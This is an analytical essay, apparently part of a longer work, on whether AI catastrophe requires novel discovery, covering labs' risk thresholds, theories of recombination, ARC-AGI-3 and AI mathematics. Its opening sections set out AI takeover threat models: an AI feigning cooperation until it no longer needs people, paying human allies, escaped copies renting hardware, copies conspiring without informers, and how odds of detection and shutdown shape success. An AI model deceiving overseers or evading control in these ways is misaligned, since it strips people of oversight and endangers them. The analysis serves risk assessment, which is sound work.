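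Waiting may be the more realistic strategy. Stalin rose to power by using a powerful post in an existing party and spending years making and breaking alliances. An AI could help companies automate their factories and power supply, and turn on people only when it no longer needed them. The AI would not have to invent anything, but people would have years to notice and change course.

### Getting caught

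How much those years matter depends on whether people would notice anything. In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky suggests that AIs could pay human allies to rent servers and buy property for them, or fool a company into thinking its machines were doing ordinary work. He expects some warning signs, but revolutions have those too, and people can go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. He also thinks that limiting AI to a few copies wouldn't remove the danger, because one escaped copy could rent hardware to run more.

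Running many copies of an AI makes secrecy harder, however. Suppose each of a million copies has a one in a million chance per day of giving the plan away. If they act independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one will give it away on the first day. Adding copies improves the odds on a task that needs only one success, such as finding a security flaw, but lowers them on a task that a single mistake would ruin.

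How people respond after catching an AI matters just as much. If a safeguard stops 93% of attempts, an attacker who can keep trying will probably succeed within ten attempts and almost certainly within fifty. If the defenders shut the attacker down after the first failure, the chance of success is only 7%. A human criminal can often try again from another address, but an AI on its developer's servers may not be able to if the developer takes the first failure seriously.

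Copies of one model are not really independent, though. They probably share blind spots, so a trap that fools one may fool them all, and a thousand copies checking a plan may all miss the same flaw. Three hundred million copies would also lack the variety of experience and opinion of three hundred million people. But if the model has no inclination to confess, a million copies may conspire without a single informer, which a million people could not hope to do.

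### Human-level on tests and at work

Any argument based on the number of copies depends on each copy being able to do the job. A model may answer exam questions better than an expert and still fail at a project that takes a week. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

Small failure rates add up over a long operation. If a plan has twenty steps and the AI gets each one right 95% of the time, it will complete the plan only about 36% of the time, unless it can notice and correct its mistakes. An AI that is secretly working against its supervisors also can't ask them for help when it gets stuck, as an office worker could. Unreliability is therefore a bigger obstacle to a takeover by AI alone than to a coup or crime in which people direct the AI and can step in.

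Running more copies can make up for some of this. If failures are random and each attempt takes few resources, an attacker can run the same step a hundred times and use the attempt that works. Extra copies don't help if they all get stuck at the same point on a problem none of them can handle.

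## The view that novelty raises the level of danger

AI companies have to decide how to handle dangerous models before anyone has settled whether catastrophe requires a novel discovery. Their safety policies fall between the two arguments. The companies treat a model that helps people make known weapons as dangerous enough to need strong safeguards, and one that could create unprecedented threats as even more dangerous.

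OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model reaches *High* if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and *Critical* if it brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, even if it never plans to release the model, and OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

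The definition of Critical concerns the threat, not whether the model makes discoveries. A threat can be unprecedented simply because nobody has ever had enough staff to carry it out. Whether a model would have to discover anything to reach Critical depends on the clauses for each field.

### OpenAI's thresholds, clause by clause

In biology and chemistry, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021. OpenAI expects such a model to make terrorist attacks with known agents more likely and more frequent.

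A model can reach Critical in biology by making a threat from start to finish without human help, and that threat can be an already regulated pathogen. It can also reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, but this criterion doesn't specify who must come up with the new idea. The expert might supply it and use the model for the routine parts of the work.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep people from attacking on a larger scale. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, which may need only known techniques, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws.

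A model meets one of the two clauses for Critical if it can find and exploit *zero-days* (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Each such flaw is new by definition, but if a model finds it with familiar search methods, it isn't a novel discovery in the strict sense, because routine use of existing knowledge produced it. The other clause covers a model that can devise and carry out novel strategies for attacking well-protected targets, given only a general goal. This clause comes closest to requiring a discovery. OpenAI considers novel operations the most serious cyber threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce".

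In AI self-improvement, a model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. One sign of Critical is a superhuman research scientist, which would presumably make discoveries. The other is a fivefold increase in the speed of progress that lasts for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement as large as the one from its reasoning model o1 to its successor o3, achieved in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the old pace. The increase would count whether it came from faster engineering or new ideas, although it may be impossible without new ideas.

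So a model could reach all six thresholds, as written, without making a novel discovery. A skeptic therefore can't cite the Critical level as evidence that AI companies accept premise 2.

However, OpenAI's tests for the Critical level in biology are narrower than its definition of that level. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the flagship model OpenAI released in September, lists creative ideas and the design of novel pathogens among the main bottlenecks to reaching Critical. All four current tests concern novel design. In one, the model must predict which mutations will appear as viruses that infect bacteria evolve in a laboratory. A model could do badly on all four and still be able to run equipment that makes a known pathogen. OpenAI says it is working to cover additional routes to harm.

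### Worse and less frequent

The main reason to treat new threats as worse is that people are less prepared for them. Doctors may already have a test or vaccine for a known disease, but OpenAI warns that society would have few safeguards against a new one that is deadly and spreads easily.

But known attacks may happen much more often. Suppose AI help leads to one attack a year with a known agent, killing 5,000 people, while a novel pathogen that would kill five million has a one in a thousand chance of being released each year. The expected toll is 5,000 deaths a year in both cases. A Critical danger therefore doesn't always have a higher expected death toll than a High one, though someone who cares most about the survival of civilization has good reason to worry more about the pathogen.

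OpenAI also considers factors other than novelty when deciding how closely to track a danger. Nuclear weapons are well known and could kill millions, yet in 2025 the company moved them out of the group of risks it tracks most closely. It explained that much of the necessary expertise is classified, that a builder would need fissile material and specialized equipment, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting.

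### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic makes a similar division in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules first published in September 2023. The policy's CB-1 threshold concerns known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel ones. Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar framework within a few months of the policy's first version, according to Anthropic (2026).

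Anthropic's thresholds have not always depended on whether a weapon is novel. In March 2025, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company added a threshold based on who receives the help, covering models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2026 it revised its CB-2 threshold to better match the danger it had in mind, and that threshold now depends on whether a model can replace rare experts.

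After this change, a model might reach the threshold for novel weapons without producing any new ideas. Suppose only fifty people in the world can solve a certain problem in weapon design, and none of them will work for terrorists. A model that had learned their methods could make this rare knowledge available to a terrorist group, which might then build a weapon nobody had built before. The relevant measure here is *uplift*, the increase in what people can do with AI help compared with what they can do without it.

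Anthropic's threshold for AI research is also about results. It is met if AI doubles the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years did between 2018 and 2024. In April 2026 the company clarified that it meant progress in what AI systems can do, since readers could have taken it to mean the productivity of researchers. Like OpenAI's test, the threshold can be met whether the extra speed comes from new ideas or from faster use of old ones. But OpenAI's test requires a fivefold increase, so a threefold increase would meet Anthropic's threshold and not OpenAI's.

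### Which models reached which level

Many of the designations are precautionary, meaning the company applied the safeguards because it couldn't show they were unnecessary. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from making chemical or biological weapons. By February 2026 its models were passing most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and the company called this a "zone of ambiguity".

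In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, a step its system card described as a precaution. On August 7, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. By September 1 it had gathered more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the threshold.

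| Date | Model | Field | Designation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's relevant models | Chemistry and biology | ASL-3 safeguards | Precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity | High | Precaution |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | AI research | Below Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold | Partly subjective judgment |
| By August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Cybersecurity | High | OpenAI's assessment |
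| August 7, 2026 | Astra | Cybersecurity | Possibly Critical | OpenAI could not rule it out |
| September 1, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity | Critical | Tests and expert assessment |
| September 3, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Biology and chemistry | High | Precaution |
| September 3, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | AI self-improvement | Below High | OpenAI's assessment |

OpenAI's precautionary High rating for Astra in biology is weak evidence that novices can now make weapons. OpenAI assigned the rating after the model passed the company's guideline scores on three of four tests, and it says that further laboratory studies could change the conclusion.

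OpenAI found that Astra meets its Critical threshold in cybersecurity, making it the first model the company has placed at its highest level. OpenAI restates both clauses of the threshold, then says that Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That description matches the clause about zero-days, which doesn't mention novel strategies. Astra seems to have qualified through that clause, so the designation doesn't show that it invented a new kind of attack.

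A judgment that a model is below a threshold can be uncertain too. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, the point at which a model could fully automate entry-level AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like.

### Companies judging themselves

A company that sets its own risk thresholds, tests its own models and can change the rules has an obvious conflict of interest. OpenAI called its framework a "living document" in *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), so revising it does not break a promise. But the revisions have given the company more freedom. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk", and that after the April 2025 revision it would consider releasing high-risk models with appropriate safeguards.

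OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a model with critical risk without comparable protection, but only if OpenAI announces the change, finds that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions make the framework more restrictive than Fortune's report suggests, which said OpenAI might release a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. However, OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions.

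The same revision removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and recalled that the first version had a Critical threshold for AI that could persuade almost anyone to act. The omission matters to anyone who thinks a takeover could succeed by known methods, since persuasion is one of the most obvious methods.

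Some of the remaining thresholds are hard to apply. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, called the High threshold in cybersecurity vague and pointed out that AI could make human hackers far more effective before it automated their work. It also said the Critical threshold sounded "extremely high". Astra met the Critical threshold less than a year and a half after OpenAI published it.

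OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that point, but it judged Astra by the thresholds of April 2025. It announced only on August 18, 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the framework to reflect future models and cover training as well as release. The announcement contained no new thresholds. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the new training practices as still in progress. Who does this work is also disputed. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the company denies this and says the team remains.

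Still, the lines have affected what companies do. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and it limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. The framework was only part of the reason, since OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic says its own policy led it to build better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content. These are the companies' own accounts, but a delayed release is a real sacrifice that outsiders can see.

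Published thresholds also let outsiders notice that persuasion has disappeared from a list, or that a company's tests cover only part of its definition. California, New York and the European Union have started to require developers to publish frameworks of this kind, which makes it harder for a company to abandon them altogether. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets such rules, has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control.

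## Whether discovery can be told apart from recombination

Applying premise 2 requires telling novel discovery from recombination. But economists have long argued that inventors mostly combine what already exists. If so, the complaint that language models only recombine also applies to human inventors such as Thomas Edison.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden used computer programs to study creativity. Her paper *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) describes three ways of producing a new idea.

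*Combination* joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. William Harvey did this when he described the heart as a pump. *Exploration* follows the rules of an accepted way of thinking to find out what they allow. In an essay for IAI, an online philosophy platform, Boden gives the example of a chemist coming up with another molecule within a particular area of chemistry. *Transformation* changes one of the rules. Chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms until August Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, which opened up a branch of chemistry.

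Boden thinks that even Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring, so counting only transformation as real discovery, as a skeptic might, would exclude most of what great scientists do. She also admits that there is no clear boundary between exploration and transformation. Any change to a rule, however trivial, makes something possible that wasn't possible before, so somebody has to judge whether the change was superficial or fundamental.

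Alan Bundy, an AI researcher, made this point in a comment on Boden's essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010). In his example, a rugby team looks for new tactics within the rules, while the sport's governing board changes the rules to make the game faster or safer. The board is also exploring, because it searches possible rules for ones that meet its aims. Boden had already answered a similar objection by saying that exploration keeps the original rules and transformation changes them. This preserves the distinction, but people can still disagree about which rules count as the original ones.

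Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. The discovery test requires historical novelty. The sign reading gives less reason to require it, because a student who works out a theorem without help shows much the same ability as the person who first proved it. But it is often hard to tell whether a language model worked out a result or took it from its training data.

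### Weitzman's half a million pairs

In *The Theory of Economic Development* (1934), Schumpeter used the word "enterprise" for carrying out new combinations. Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) presents a model of economic growth based on a similar idea. Weitzman compares research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plants to get better varieties. Each new idea can then be crossed with others, so knowledge builds on itself.

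A set of *n* ideas contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. A thousand facts therefore make 499,500 pairs, which Patel rounds to half a million, and about 166 million triples. Someone who spent a minute on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need a little over four years for the pairs and almost 1,400 years for the triples. One more fact would add 1,000 pairs and 499,500 triples.

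So researchers won't run out of combinations, and Weitzman concludes that growth depends in the end on their ability to turn a surplus of possible ideas into usable ones. Suppose one pair in 10,000 is worth pursuing, or about 50 of the 499,500. A judge who recognizes all 50 and rejects 99% of the rest will still approve about 5,000 bad pairs, so only about one in a hundred of the approved pairs will be worth pursuing.

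AI could change this a great deal if judging takes only thought. A million copies of a model, each spending a minute on a triple, would get through all 166 million in under three hours. But thought is often not enough. Weitzman's example, according to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, was Edison's search for a light bulb filament, which involved combining thousands of materials with the rest of his design. A million advisers could have suggested materials, but somebody would still have had to make and test the bulbs.

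Boden thought in 2009 that combination was the hardest kind of creativity for computers. A program could pair ideas endlessly, but it lacked the knowledge of the world that lets people see which pairs are interesting. Language models now have much of that knowledge, which is why Patel finds their record of discovery puzzling. One proposed remedy is to have a model continually draw pairs of ideas from its memory and look for links, while a second model discards the worthless ones. By a rough upper estimate, this would make the system twenty times as expensive to run, and the second model would still have to be good at telling which links are worthwhile.

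Results are easiest to judge where a computer can check them. Boden notes that programs that design engines can select their own best results, but a person usually has to do this for programs that make art. A computer can also check whether an attack on a piece of software works, or whether a formal proof is correct. This may help explain why METR found the clearest acceleration in software flaws and mathematics. The difference in how easily results can be checked also suggests that an AI system could become very good at finding harmful combinations in one field while remaining poor at this in another.

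### Unusual combinations in papers and patents

Two large studies have tried to measure combination directly. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, examined 17.9 million research papers. For every pair of works in a paper's reference list, they noted which two journals the works came from. Then they shuffled the citations between papers at random, keeping the number each paper gave and received, to see how often each pair of journals would appear together by chance.

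Uzzi and colleagues counted a pair as conventional if it appeared more often than chance predicted, and as unusual if it appeared less often. They gave each paper one score for its typical pairing and another for its more unusual pairings. A paper passed on the second score if roughly a tenth or more of its pairings were rarer than chance predicted. They called a paper a hit if it was among the 5% most cited within eight years. The figures below are for papers published from 1990 to 2000.

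| Typical pairing | Includes unusual pairings | Hits per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional than most | Yes | 9.11 |
| More conventional than most | No | 5.82 |
| Less conventional than most | Yes | 5.33 |
| Less conventional than most | No | 2.05 |

The most successful papers were mostly conventional, with a few unusual pairings. Unusual pairings appeared in 49.7% of papers with three or more authors, compared with 36.1% of papers by one author. A likely reason is that several people know more than one person does. A language model has read more than any team, so it ought to have an advantage in finding such pairings.

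The results show how influential papers tend to use earlier work, but they don't establish that discovery is only recombination. Pairs of journals only roughly represent pairs of ideas, and citations measure influence, not importance. The method also can't detect a new concept. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity listed no references, so it would have had no pairings to score.

Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, studied American patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label each invention with codes for the technologies that make it new, choosing from about 161,000 codes. Of the patents studied, 77% had at least two codes. The share with only one fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12% by the end of the period.

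About 60% of new patents used a new combination of technology codes, and the other 40% reused an old one. This ratio stayed roughly constant for almost two hundred years, but the number of codes grew much more slowly after about 1870. Youn and colleagues conclude that invention now comes almost entirely from combining existing technologies.

That conclusion depends on what the Patent Office counts as a technology. When examiners create a code, they relabel older patents that used the same thing, so an idea that seemed new at the time can look like an existing part in the data. The codes are also poor at picking out breakthroughs. The patent on recombinant DNA, which helped to found modern biotechnology, is a fairly narrow combination by this measure, because 20 of its 24 codes come from a single class of technology.

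Discovery is easier to tell apart from recombination in chemistry, where the building blocks have standard definitions. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, broke anti-allergy drugs down into functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that give a molecule its properties. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 13% contained a group that no earlier drug in the data had used, and 79% combined known groups in a new way. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with new groups raised their makers' share prices more and received more citations from later patents.

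Teng's work shows that people can separate new ingredients from new mixtures, and that investors value new ingredients more. But a drug or poison made entirely from known chemical groups can still have an effect that no earlier one had, so a system that could only recombine those groups could still be dangerous.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, made one of the clearest discoveries by combination. His reading led him to propose that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, which nobody had suggested before. The disease causes attacks in which the blood vessels in the fingers tighten, usually because of cold.

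*EpiphaNet*, which presents a software tool for making discoveries of this kind, describes Swanson's steps. He began with papers on Raynaud's disease, a few of which reported that patients' blood was unusually thick and their red blood cells unusually stiff. He then searched papers about blood whose titles didn't mention Raynaud's disease, and learned that fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Together, the two groups of papers implied a connection between fish oil and Raynaud's disease, but they did not cite each other, and nobody had written the connection down.

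His proposal was only a hypothesis. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil, without knowing which. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time before an attack began in the cold rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. Among patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, five of the eleven on fish oil had no attack during at least one follow-up test, compared with one of the nine on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease did not benefit.

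In his letter *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*, Swanson (1989) claimed an early report of this trial as support for his method. The claim is fair, but the support is limited. The trial was small, and the researchers said they tried fish oil because it helps blood vessels respond when blood is in short supply. Their result doesn't show that Swanson's reasoning, which relied on the thickness of blood, was correct.

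The fish-oil hypothesis is a recombination by the definitions used here, because it joins published facts in a fairly simple chain. It also closely resembles the medical discovery Patel wanted from language models, so a model that did what Swanson did would pass Patel's version of the test without making a novel discovery in the strict sense.

Swanson's case also shows how much depends on choosing which links to test. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a computer search for things indirectly linked to Raynaud's disease. Fish oil ranked 1,025th by number of links and 1,512th by a more refined statistical measure. Nobody had tested all the items above it, so some of them may have been useful too. But a laboratory that could run only ten trials and worked down either list would not have reached fish oil.

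### If everything is recombination

According to an essay published by O'Reilly, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, thinks that language models only combine old ideas and that this can't lead to significant new discoveries. His examples of discoveries that go far beyond recombination are Copernicus's Sun-centered system, Einstein's relativity and Jennifer Doudna's work on CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. Patel has the opposite complaint, that models fail to connect what they know. Both could be right if models make many connections but few good ones.

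A defender of the combination tradition can describe Wolf's examples as combinations of things that already existed. The CRISPR tool uses a defense that bacteria already had against viruses, and Einstein drew on existing mathematics and known problems in physics. With enough effort, someone could probably describe every discovery this way.

If every discovery counts as recombination, the term can't help anyone decide which AI systems are dangerous. Every book in English recombines words that were already in use, but we can't infer from this whether a particular person could write a good one. If "recombination" covers relativity and the atomic bomb, a system that can only recombine might still produce something equally important. Skeptics who say that models merely recombine need a narrower definition that excludes some discoveries.

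The economist Brian Arthur, one of the best-known defenders of the combination view, says in *Does Technology Evolve?* (2009) that new technologies come from existing ones, but that people occasionally also put a newly discovered phenomenon to use. Existing instruments may help them find the phenomenon, but they can't get it just by rearranging what they already know. The atomic bomb depended on such a discovery. In 1938 chemists in Berlin bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, the first clear sign that the atoms had split. Before then, nobody could have designed a working atomic bomb from known explosives and machines. So in 1930 the path reading would have been right about nuclear weapons.

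### Three questions about novelty

Whether a result is a discovery is easier to discuss as three separate questions: whether it is absent from the public record, whether it needs a new concept, and whether it needs new experimental evidence. The answers can differ, as these cases show.

| Case | Absent from the public record at the time? | Needs a new concept? | Needs new experimental evidence? |
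|---|---|---|---|
| A nerve agent with published chemistry | No | No | No |
| A theorem proved by standard methods | Yes | No | No |
| Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis | Yes | No | Only to confirm it |
| Edison's filament | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kekulé's benzene ring | Yes | Yes | Only to confirm it |
| Nuclear fission | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A result can be known to some people but missing from the public record, as with secret government weapons research and the tacit knowledge of laboratory workers. An AI system that worked out a classified method for itself would not have made a novel discovery, because the method already existed. It could still give the method to people who could not otherwise get it.

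Deciding whether a result needs a new concept takes more judgment. The RAND commentary suggests looking for an idea that makes people say "I get it now" once someone explains it, and that lets them reach further insights. Most of AI's famous scientific successes up to mid-2025 fall short of this standard. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned its creators a Nobel Prize, but the commentary classes it as an answer to a very hard computational problem that scientists already understood. As of June 2025, the commentary's author had found no case of a language model producing a new concept comparable to Kekulé's ring. Someone would have to examine each newer result in METR's collection to decide whether it contains such a concept.

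Needing new evidence is different from needing a new idea. Many people have looked at a map and noticed that South America seems to fit against Africa. But most geologists did not accept that continents move until the 1960s, after surveys of the ocean floor provided evidence that the map could not.

An attack with a known chemical or biological agent may require nothing new, although the attackers may lack practical knowledge that isn't public. A cyberattack may need only something that isn't public, such as a zero-day, which an attacker can often test on a copy of the software. A new pathogen might not require a new concept either, since biologists already understand a good deal about how viruses change. But its makers would probably need experiments, because nobody can yet reliably predict how a new virus will behave in people. Better predictions from a system like AlphaFold could reduce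 the number of experiments without supplying a new concept.

A new concept seems most likely to matter for runaway self-improvement, because progress might depend on a new architecture for AI models, though researchers would also have to run experiments to find out whether it worked. A coup by machines that already run the army might require nothing new. An AI without that control might need something like Yudkowsky's microscopic factory, which would take a lot of experimental evidence and perhaps new concepts too. It would also need to know how people would react, which it could hardly test with a trial takeover because the trial would warn them.

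Wolf's doubt concerns new concepts, and most of these routes don't clearly require a new concept. Where experiments are the obstacle, some protection would remain even if language models became as inventive as Kekulé.

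## Whether failure to discover shows inability to handle unfamiliar obstacles

If a failure to discover is a sign that a system can't handle unfamiliar obstacles, a system that makes no discoveries would fail at any large undertaking, even one made up of familiar steps, because big plans go wrong in unexpected ways. A supplier closes, or a program crashes for a reason that isn't in the manual. If a plan meets thirty surprises, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of requiring a new idea, the chance that none of them does is about 4% (0.9³⁰), so a system that never had new ideas would almost certainly get stuck.

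The weak point is the phrase "new idea", which can mean new to the worker or new to the world. A competent worker can get past a surprise without adding anything to human knowledge, as when Barnett and Gillen's rocket designer has to find another steel supplier. One in ten may be a fair guess for the share of surprises that need an idea new to the worker. But if only one in a thousand needs an idea new to the world, a plan with thirty surprises has a 97% chance of needing no such idea.

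Even if the two abilities differ only in degree, as a skeptic might answer, failure at the harder task is weak evidence of inability at the easier one. Someone who can't clear two meters in the high jump may still clear one meter easily. The skeptic therefore needs Wyeth's further point, that failure is stronger evidence of inability in a system that knows so much. That suspicion is reasonable, and researchers can test it directly by giving models unfamiliar problems.

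### Learning a game without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built a test for this purpose. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small video games played on a grid of colored cells. The player can press a few keys, select a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the rules or how to win, so the player has to experiment, work out what the objects do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

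The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help as little as possible. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people finished each game, not that each person could finish them all.

A model's score depends on both whether it wins and how many actions it takes. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the model took, the level score is (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean a model won half the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates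 that the average human tester scores only 48% on the public games.

When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% using the foundation's Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use.

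In a separate run, Astra could write and run its own code. One game was a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra started with a program for finding its way, added rules for combat, and then modeled how the patrols moved. It used another program to check its predictions against what it saw. Mazes and search programs are old, so none of this was a discovery. But Astra kept going through one unfamiliar obstacle after another, which it shouldn't have been able to do if failure to discover shows an inability to handle such obstacles.

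### The dispute over 99.9%

Astra also scored 99.9% on a second harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. On the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The second harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. On this harness, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

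OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July. The setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also cut off the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

Many people then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the harder private games. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

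The foundation distrusts special harnesses because their builders can put their own solutions into them. One harness took Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another. This objection applies less to OpenAI's memory features, because they contain no strategies for the games and developers can use them for other work. The lower score is better for comparing models, but the higher one is more relevant to danger, since a criminal or an army would run the model with the best memory available.

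Even the higher score is limited evidence about catastrophe. In these games the same action always has the same effect, a winning move exists, and nobody changes the rules to stop the player, whereas people resisting a takeover would. ARC Prize also says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

A skeptic may also suspect that OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' color code in its reasoning without being given it. The foundation deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones, which makes such preparation harder but doesn't rule it out.

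### A model that could prove theorems but not play games

GPT-5.6 Sol is evidence against treating discovery as a measure of general ability. OpenAI credits it with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, yet it scored 7.8% on games that ordinary people finish. Poor memory settings explain part of the failure, but with better settings it still scored below the average human tester on the public games.

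According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models do well in a field when they know a lot about it and have an exact way to check their answers. Mathematics meets both conditions, so a model could make discoveries there and still fail at an unfamiliar game. If this is right, proving a new theorem is weak evidence that a model could run a conspiracy, because a plotter may not learn for months whether a step has worked.

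Sol's record doesn't refute the sign reading, however. On the sign reading, a system that can't discover can't cope with unfamiliar obstacles, but Sol discovered something and coped badly. A counterexample would be a system that copes well and has never discovered anything. Plenty of people fit that description, but it's hard to find an AI that clearly does, because Astra, which did so well on the games, has also produced new mathematics.

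### Open problems and the Riemann Hypothesis

Lists of open problems are useful here because mathematicians compiled them before anyone knew which problems AI would solve. By August 2026, AI had helped with three problems from well-known lists. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial functions can be reversed. The conjecture was on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of eighteen problems for the next century. Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled a question about number sieves from Ben Green's list of 100 problems. Astra settled half of another problem on Green's list by constructing a "non-sofic group", an algebraic structure that finite ones can't approximate.

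This is good evidence that AI can contribute to new mathematics, but weak evidence that problems are being solved faster. Mathematicians solved 13 problems from Green's list between 2019 and 2025, or just under two a year. In roughly the first eight months of 2026, they and AI settled three, counting the half-solved one. If solutions came at random at the old rate, the chance of three or more in eight months would be about one in eight. On a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, nobody had credited AI with any solutions, and recent progress was slower than before 2010.

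The mathematician Paul Erdős left a much longer list. Solutions credited to AI rose sharply in 2026, and the overall rate of solutions seems to have risen too. But the overall rate had already gone up in 2024, for reasons nobody has explained well, and many of the dates are only the publication years of papers cited for the solutions. Counting papers doesn't help much either, because it doesn't measure their quality. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743.

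In November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Lean's developers and users certified it the next day. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, some forecasters had expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested a month earlier that humans and AI might solve it by 2050.

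It isn't clear whether the AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis contains a new concept. In March, Tao said mathematicians prized such problems partly because they were fairly sure a solution would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas (quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). But the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says no human fully understands the proof yet. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the written version at 60,000 pages, and Alpöge has said he bets most of it is unnecessary.

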